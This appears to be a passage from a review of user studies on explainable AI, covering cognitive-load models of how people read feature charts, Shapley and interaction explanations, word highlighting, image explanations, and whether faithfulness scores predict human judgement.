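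Suppose a model has six features, whose curves have 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 turning points. That makes 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 13 chunks. If we smooth the first curve until it has one turning point, turn the next three into lollipops and drop the last two, the load falls to 2 + 3β, which is 3.5 if β is 0.5 (an invented value). COGAM smooths curves by penalizing changes in slope when it fits the model. It uses a greedy search to choose which features to straighten or remove, and tracks how much accuracy each simplification loses.

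Abdul and colleagues estimated α and β from how long people took to read and memorise charts. They then mapped the trade-off between load and accuracy on four datasets, picked versions of COGAM that looked better than the two standard models, and tested them with 398 users. They report that COGAM can reduce load without losing accuracy, or gain accuracy without adding load. According to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, an article from their university, the study also measured how well people remembered the explanations and applied them to new cases. Because the researchers picked promising versions in advance, the study shows only that some simplified charts are good compromises.

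The formula doesn't account for the reader. A cardiologist may see a familiar U-shaped curve as one item, but COGAM always counts it as two. Reading time is also only one way to calibrate such a count. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) study the peaks and troughs of similar curves by asking viewers how much load they perceive.

COGAM's main limitation here is that it treats every feature separately. If a model depends on an interaction such as the one in "not bad", COGAM's chart will be easy to read but leave the interaction out. Including it would require a chart for the pair of features, and the formula has no weight for such a chart.

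### CoAX, a simulated reader

User studies are expensive, so Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim built a model, described in *CoAX* (2026), to simulate how people use feature scores to guess an AI system's output. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while guessing. Each student worked with two of three versions: no explanation, importance scores (which are never negative), and attributions (which also show the direction of each effect). Students concentrated on a few of the five features when they had no explanation, but those given attributions all added up the bars, at least roughly.

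CoAX's memory stores earlier examples and compares each new case with them. An example x′ influences the guess for a new case x according to

$$S(x, x') = e^{-c\,d(x,x')}\,(\Delta t)^{-0.5}$$

where d is the distance between the two cases, c is how strongly the reader discounts less similar examples, and Δt is the time since the reader saw x′. The probability of guessing a label is that label's share of the total influence. Suppose a reader remembers two equally similar examples, one with label A from one minute ago and one with label B from four minutes ago. The older one counts half as much, so the reader guesses A with a probability of 2/3. A retrieval threshold removes examples that have faded too far, and another parameter sets how many features the reader attends to.

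In the main study, 335 online participants guessed outputs on three datasets, always with five features. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses. The last column covers participants who had practised with attributions but no longer saw them.

| Dataset | No explanation | Importance shown | Attributions shown | Attributions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68 | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Forest type | 58 | 62 | 95 | 57 |
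| Wine quality | 61 | 65 | 84 | 67 |

Visible attributions helped a great deal, because the participants only had to add up the bars. Much less of this benefit remained once the bars were gone. According to the paper's text, when no explanations were shown, people who had trained with them did significantly better than people who had never seen any. But only one of the six comparisons in the paper's tests was significant, the one for importance scores on the wine data.

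Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoAX to each participant and compared it with three standard machine learning models. In every condition, CoAX gave the participants' actual answers a higher probability than the other models did. It also had a slightly better BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower, when participants had no explanations and when they had importance scores. When they had attributions, CoAX scored 25.7, worse than a nearest-neighbour model at 22.3 and a small neural network at 21.3, although the table highlights CoAX as the best. Across the groups, the average accuracy of the simulated readers had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the participants, although the simulated readers' settings had been fitted to the same people. On the income data, the simulated readers were 3 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the participants.

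The fitted number of features averaged between 2.3 and 3.8, depending on the strategy. The fitting procedure allowed no more than four, and some of the standard deviations reported for the fitted values are too large for the ranges the paper gives. I would not treat these averages as evidence of a limit on human attention, even though they are close to Cowan's limit of four chunks.

The researchers then simulated explanations with one to nine features. Without an explanation, accuracy fell as the number of features grew. Importance scores made this drop smaller, and with attributions accuracy rose. This predicted rise is the least convincing result, because CoAX, as described, includes nothing that would make nine bars harder to add up than five. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present these results as hypotheses that still need testing on people.

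### Rules or weights

The same researchers built a second model, CoXAM, in *Rules or Weights?* (2026) to compare two kinds of global explanation, a decision tree and a linear model with one weight per feature. CoXAM stores each weight as one memory chunk. A tree takes more chunks because the reader has to remember the feature and threshold in each question, where each branch leads and the label at each end. A full tree with two levels takes 16 chunks, for 3 features, 3 thresholds, 6 branches and 4 labels. The simpler of the two linear models in the study had only three weights, so it takes three chunks.

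A chunk is easier for CoXAM to retrieve if the reader has used it often or recently, and retrieval fails below a threshold that differs between people. Other parameters set how noisy a reader's decisions are and how much the reader dislikes spending time. CoXAM tends to choose the strategy with the highest value of

$$V = P(\text{correct}) - \gamma T$$

where T is the time in seconds and γ is the price of a second. If γ is 0.02, a strategy that is right 80% of the time and takes ten seconds is worth 0.60. A quicker one that is right 75% of the time and takes six seconds is worth 0.63, so the simulated reader prefers it.

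The study had 340 participants, six features and two datasets, on wine quality and mushrooms. Participants who could see the tree guessed the AI's output correctly 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wine. When they had to recall it, both figures fell to 64%. People given weights did about equally well whether or not they could see them, as we would expect if weights take fewer chunks. Weights are not the better explanation in general, though, since people who could see them were right only 66% of the time for mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear.

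The study also found that people's accuracy didn't differ significantly between trees with two and three levels, or between linear models with three and six weights. Complexity may still matter, because the study's measures of human performance didn't include response time, and in the alien experiments more complex explanations took people longer to use. In the interviews that preceded the study, some people had also ignored the features with small effects, which would let them handle six weights by using only two or three. CoXAM similarly uses fewer features when time is penalized more heavily.

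Once fitted, CoXAM differed in accuracy from the human groups by 1.8 percentage points on average when guessing outputs, and by 5.5 points when changing a feature to get a different output. However, for people who saw the mushroom tree, a baseline that followed the tree with occasional random errors had a better BIC. CoXAM is more useful for suggesting why an explanation fails, for example because people can't remember the thresholds, than for deciding how many scores to show.

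### When grouping features helps

Grouping features can shorten a list of scores. If we divide ten features into groups of four, three and three and treat each group as one feature, the 55 scores become six, one for each group and one for each pair of groups. But the scores for the 12 pairs within groups become part of the group scores, and the scores for the other 33 pairs are combined into three.

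Whether a group becomes one chunk depends first on what the reader already knows. "Blood pressure" is a single idea to a doctor, even if the model receives several readings. "Factor 3" is a new concept that the reader has to look up, and the alien experiments suggest that looking it up may take longer than reading the group's members in full. A phrase such as "not bad" makes a good group because readers already understand it as a unit.

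The grouping also has to suit the model. If one blood pressure reading adds 3 to a risk score and another subtracts 3, the group scores zero, and a doctor would conclude that blood pressure didn't matter. TimeSHAP merges old events into one group, which can hide opposing effects in the same way. A simple check is to score the members separately, add up the absolute values, and compare the total with the absolute value of the group's score. If the group's value is much smaller, its members have opposing effects or are redundant. It also helps to ask a few readers what would happen if one member changed. If they can't say, they haven't learned what the group does.

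Leaving out small scores has a similar risk. If five of our 55 scores are 1 and the other 50 are 0.1, the top five account for only half of the total, but a reader who sees only those five could take them for all of it. A line for "everything else" adds very little to read and makes the omission visible.

### When explanations save effort

An explanation can also reduce mental effort. In the CoXAM study, the tree spared people the effort of recalling it, and participants in the CoAX study had much less reasoning to do when they could see the attributions.

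*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* describes an experiment in which people assessed job applicants with AI advice and heatmaps. Some found the heatmaps overwhelming, and many complained of time pressure. The researchers repeated the experiment with 143 students and no time limit, but the explanations still didn't improve their performance.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that clinicians who agreed with a model's recommendation took a median of 38 seconds per case with an explanation and 48 without. The cases with explanations always came second, so practice may account for some of the difference. When clinicians disagreed with the model, they took 84 seconds with an explanation and 61 without, though this difference was not statistically significant. The paper attributes the quicker decisions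 to over-reliance on the explanations, which would mean that clinicians saved time partly by checking the recommendation less carefully.

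## How people read explanations of interactions, sequences and images

People can read an explanation quickly and like it, yet still be wrong about what the model will do. Some studies test understanding by asking participants to predict the model's output or identify the features it uses, and then checking their answers. Others ask participants to rate how clear, satisfying or trustworthy the explanation seemed. Designers need to know this too, but the ratings don't measure understanding.

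### Ordinary Shapley charts

Rozenblit and Keil found that people lower their estimate of how well they understand a device or a natural phenomenon once they are asked to explain it. They named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same effect in people who read Shapley values. Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending site and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. The shading of each entry showed its Shapley value. The model was a random forest with only seven features.

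Chromik and colleagues studied 40 people who took part with a moderator and 107 crowd workers who took part alone. Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell after the researchers tested it. The researchers had expected this partly because Shapley values hide interactions. Someone who knows which features raised the risk in a few cases may feel able to predict all the other cases. The fall suggests that ratings collected without a test are too high, though it doesn't measure how much the participants understood, since hard questions can lower the confidence even of people who understand well. Some of the studies below report little besides ratings collected without a test.

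*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three charts of the same scores in two experiments with 546 participants. The charts were an ordinary bar chart, a waterfall plot and a force plot. A waterfall plot starts each bar where the previous one ended, so the bars lead from the average prediction to the prediction being explained. A force plot puts the positive contributions on one side of the prediction and the negative ones on the other. In the main experiment, participants used two of the three charts to answer multiple-choice questions about predicted house prices. The questions covered which features mattered most, whether they raised or lowered the price, and how the contributions added up.

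Collaris and colleagues expected waterfall plots and force plots to work better than bar charts. Instead, bar charts and waterfall plots did equally well, even on questions about adding up feature contributions, which waterfall plots emphasise. Force plots seemed to do worse. Participants' skills and experience made no difference to this pattern. The researchers tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler. That seems right, although they chose their sample size to detect medium-sized differences, so they could have missed a small one.

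These questions test only whether people can read the chart. A reader could read the Shapley values for "not bad" correctly and still be unable to predict the model's output for "bad" alone.

### Displays of interactions

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) asked 32 laypeople to help design explanations for decisions in health, safety, finance and education. The participants chose and sorted cards showing twelve forms of explanation, including feature scores, similar examples, decision trees and feature interactions, and discussed them in interviews. From this, the researchers identified the strengths and weaknesses of each form for purposes such as detecting bias or learning from the AI. The exercise is a good way to find out what people want from an explanation, but it can't establish whether laypeople draw the right conclusions from an interaction display, because choosing a card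 is different from using it.

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) describes a tool for machine learning experts that adds the features of an interaction one at a time. For a model of bike rentals, the first curve shows the average prediction for each hour of the day, with peaks at rush hour. If the user adds "weekend", FINCH draws a second curve from weekend records only, which lacks the rush-hour peaks. Adding "winter" narrows the records to winter weekends.

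An optional view in FINCH separates a new feature's overall effect from its interaction with earlier features. In an invented example, the model predicts 300 rentals at noon on weekends, and winter lowers predictions by 100 on average. FINCH shifts the weekend curve down by 100 and draws it as a dotted line, which passes through 200 at noon. If the actual curve for winter weekends is at 150 at noon, the gap of −50 is the interaction. Because FINCH selects real records instead of masking features, correlations in the data can also contribute to this gap, as with conditional masking.

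Five machine learning experts who already knew SHAP well tried the tool, first with guidance on the bike data and then by themselves on a diabetes dataset. They quickly understood the basic idea of selecting similar records, though some needed help once there were several features. All five struggled with the view that separates out the interaction, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

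The same five people gave FINCH an average of 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which Kleinau and colleagues describe as excellent. So users can rate a tool highly overall even when they have trouble with the part that displays the interaction. With five participants and no comparison group, the study can't establish whether FINCH improves understanding, but it does give reason to doubt that laypeople could use such a display without training.

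### Grouping features with iSHAP

*Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cueppers and Vreeken, 2024) presents iSHAP, a method that aims to make interactions easier to read by showing fewer numbers. It divides the features into groups of interacting features and gives each group one score. In the earlier model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, each feature has a Shapley value of 1. The natural division puts x₁ in one group and x₂ and x₃ in another, with scores of 1 and 2.

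iSHAP chooses how to group features by balancing the complexity of the explanation against how well it represents the model. A single group containing every feature would reproduce the prediction exactly but explain nothing, while putting each feature in its own group would leave out all the interactions.

Trying every division is impossible for large inputs. There are 115,975 ways to divide ten features into groups and about 52 trillion ways to divide twenty. iSHAP therefore uses a statistical test to discard divisions that can't be the best, which saves time and keeps features from being grouped together because of noise in the sampled outputs. A test of this kind can't reject an interaction that the model computes but that doesn't exist in the world.

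In experiments without people, iSHAP represented models more accurately than SHAP and n-Shapley values did. A user study suggested that people also see its explanations as more interpretable and trustworthy. This is encouraging for a method meant to be readable, but the result concerns people's impressions, and they may prefer a short list simply because it is short.

The grouping also limits which interactions an explanation can show, because each feature belongs to only one group. If age interacts with both smoking and blood pressure, the explanation must either put all three in one group or leave out one of the two interactions. As with any grouping, a single score for "not bad" doesn't show what the model would do if one of the words were missing.

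### Highlighted words and phrases

Explanations of text usually colour the important words. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read the colours as intended. They showed people sentences with words in stronger or weaker shades of red and asked them to rate how important one of the words was to the model, from 1 to 7. In the first two studies the shades were random, so if people consistently rated longer words higher, the reason had to be how they read the display.

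In the first study, 50 crowd workers each rated 150 short English reviews. The second used a fact-checking task with 25 German speakers. In the third, 60 more people saw English sentences with real Integrated Gradients scores. The researchers compared effect sizes in the first study and found that colour strength had by far the largest influence on the ratings, so people weren't ignoring the explanation. But word length also influenced ratings in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. The researchers suspect the initial rise occurred because longer words have a larger coloured area.

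In two of the studies, people also gave words lower ratings when the sentence was longer. In the first, they gave higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative meaning, which suggests that they confused what affected the model's prediction with what would have mattered to them. One participant rated a full stop only 3, although it was red, because they weren't sure why punctuation would be important. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for mistakes in a model, because they may not believe an explanation that correctly shows the model relying on punctuation.

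Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the third study. Showing the scores as bars, separate from the text, removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to cancel out the expected errors removed a drift in the ratings over the session but introduced a new distortion related to word length. Most other effects remained under both remedies. The study covered only single words, but a coloured phrase fills more space than any of its words, so readers may overrate phrases for the same reason, and bars seem the safer choice for phrases too.

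Singh and colleagues tested explanations of phrases by showing people the trees from agglomerative contextual decomposition. They report that the trees helped participants identify the more accurate of two networks and increased their trust in a network's outputs. Identifying the better network is a measured result, but a person can do it without understanding how the network combines words. Greater trust is an improvement only if the outputs are reliable.

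Liu and Zhang's study of ReX gives more direct evidence about word order, because the students had to predict the model's output and did much better with rules that included order and distance. It gives little evidence about whether people understand explanations of delays or of when something happened. Fraud analysts recognised a familiar pattern in one TimeSHAP explanation, but they could have done so without understanding the model.

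### Parts of an image

Shitole and colleagues tested whether their Structured Attention Graphs, which show several sufficient regions and what happens when patches are missing, help people predict a classifier's behaviour. They randomly assigned 60 engineering students to three groups. For each of ten photographs, the students saw two versions with different parts hidden and predicted which one the model would score higher for the original label. They answered first without an explanation and then with their group's explanation, which was a graph, a Grad-CAM heatmap or an I-GOS heatmap.

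Students answered an average of 8.6 out of ten questions correctly with the graph. With the heatmaps they averaged 5.3 and 5.4, hardly better than the 5 expected from guessing. Students with the graph were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those with heatmaps were about equally confident either way. The graphs took longer to read, but the large gain in accuracy seems worth the extra time.

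The questions suited the graphs, because a graph lists the model's confidence for many partly hidden versions of the same photograph. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. They still had to combine information from the graph, because it didn't include the two versions in the question. But we can't conclude that they would do as well on a different photograph.

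A follow-up with 40 more students tested one version that kept the graph but removed the clicking, and another that kept the clicking but showed only the sufficient regions, without the smaller regions below them. Both led to significantly fewer right answers than the full version. The second result suggests that a list of sufficient regions isn't enough to predict the model, and that people can use the extra information about how missing patches change the model's confidence. However, these students were new recruits, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the full and reduced versions.

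A good explanation should also be more useful than simply looking at the model's outputs. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, preregistering their main hypotheses and analysis. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks that differ in leg position, and trained a network to tell them apart. Colour gave the network extra information when the leg position was ambiguous. The shape of the blocks was also related to the type of animal, but the background and posture were not.

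Participants decided whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the network. The first group saw a plain grid of 50 images, sorted by the network's output. The second saw counterfactuals, which are generated versions of an image across which the output gradually changes. The third saw concepts, which are patterns found automatically inside the network, with the matching areas highlighted in example images. The researchers collected 240 responses and analysed 192. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

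| Attribute | Relevant? | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 86 | 100 | 46 |
| Colour | Yes | 59 | 82 | 32 |
| Block shape | Yes | 93 | 90 | 32 |
| Background | No | 96 | 79 | 19 |
| Posture | No | 70 | 71 | 32 |
| All five | | 81 | 85 | 32 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid. They helped people notice the legs and colour, but also led some to think the background mattered, because it changed very slightly in the generated images. People did worse with concepts than they would have by guessing. Many expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and by itself, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal, and highlighting the whole animal can't separate its colour from its shape. Heatmaps and sufficient regions have the same limitation.

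The comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers excluded some people after reading their written answers. They removed those who seemed to have badly misunderstood the task or had copied the same answer for every attribute. They excluded 9 of the 80 people in the grid group, but 18 in the counterfactual group and 21 in the concept group. If the harder displays caused some of the misunderstandings, the exclusions make those displays look better in the table than they were.

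The answer key is also debatable. Changing an animal's posture moved the network's output about as much as changing the shape of its blocks. Sixt and colleagues counted posture as irrelevant because the direction of the change was unpredictable. But an effect can change direction because it depends on the rest of the image, which would make it an interaction. A participant who answered that posture mattered may have noticed a real effect.

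In earlier trials for this study, people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Asking people whether they would trust or deploy a model is therefore a poor test of whether they understand it.

### Faithfulness scores and human judgement

Researchers often evaluate explanations with scores that a computer can calculate, such as deletion tests, instead of studying users. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these scores predict how people respond. The study compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ only in what replaces a masked feature, against showing no explanation. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in areas such as credit, health and payment fraud. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and usually an explanation, decided whether there was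 a risk, rated their confidence, and rated any explanation as confusing or clear.

The table shows four of the versions. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. The last three columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Clarity is relative to the average explanation, while confidence and accuracy are relative to no explanation.

| What replaces masked features | Deletion | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
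|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Values from cases with a chosen model output | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values consistent with the unmasked features | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

People found the version with the best deletion score the least clear. The version with the best insertion score, which also concentrated its scores on the fewest features, was the second least clear. Across individual cases, people did not find more faithful or sparser explanations clearer. They were no more confident when an explanation was more faithful, and they were less confident when it was sparser. This is further evidence against assuming that people will find the shortest explanation the easiest.

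None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a warning of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The risk is real, but greater confidence doesn't prove that people relied too much on the advice. Stronger evidence would be that people with explanations followed wrong predictions more often. The statement in the abstract that explanations "consistently" raised confidence is also too strong, since two versions had odds ratios of only 1.02 and 1.11.

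The study doesn't rule out that some explanations help. The best version had an odds ratio for accuracy of 1.19, and its standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. An odds ratio near the upper end would be a useful improvement.

The paper tested only whether the computed scores predict clarity and confidence, which are both impressions, so its conclusion that the scores are a poor guide to usefulness goes further than its evidence. An accurate explanation of a complicated model may well look more confusing than one that leaves out the complications. Faithfulness scores remain necessary for checking an explanation against the model, but they can't replace a test of what people learn from the explanation.

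### Testing whether interaction scores help

To test whether an interaction explanation helps, we can ask people who have seen it to predict the model's output on a changed input, and compare their predictions with those of people who saw a shorter explanation without interactions. For example, readers might see an explanation of the phrase "not bad" and then predict the output when one word is missing, by adding up the scores that still apply.

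| Scores shown for "not", "bad" and the pair | Prediction for "not" alone | Prediction for "bad" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 1, 0, no pair score | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index: 1, 0, 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2-Shapley values: −1, −2, 4 | −1 | −2 |
| Actual output | −1 | −2 |

The second row contains an interaction score, but readers who use it this way do no better than readers who saw only Shapley values. So a study of "interaction explanations" could fail because it used the wrong index, even if participants understood everything they saw.

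Adding pair scores to an explanation could also fail because readers would have more arithmetic to do. People in the CoAX study did well with attributions because they had only five bars to add up. Including all the pairs would give them 15 numbers. To predict what happens without one feature, they would have to leave out its own score and four pair scores. People could then make worse predictions from more faithful scores, and only a test on people would reveal this.

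The questions need to include inputs where the interaction matters and inputs where it doesn't. The longer explanation has an unfair advantage if every question depends on an interaction, as was partly the case in the ReX study, and the shorter one will look sufficient if hardly any do. A fair mix would match how often interactions change the model's output on real inputs. Changed inputs should be ordinary where possible, such as a reworded sentence or a different loan application, because people rarely need to predict what a model does with a half-masked text.

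A third group should see only examples of inputs and outputs, like the grid that did well against counterfactuals and concepts. The researchers should record time and confidence as well as accuracy, to tell whether people know when they are likely to be wrong.

Testing whether people can predict a model's output matters less when they can run the model themselves. The experts who tried FINCH kept changing feature values to see how the prediction changed, and someone who can do that doesn't need to predict the result. For these users, it is more useful to test whether interaction scores lead them to try the right changes sooner.
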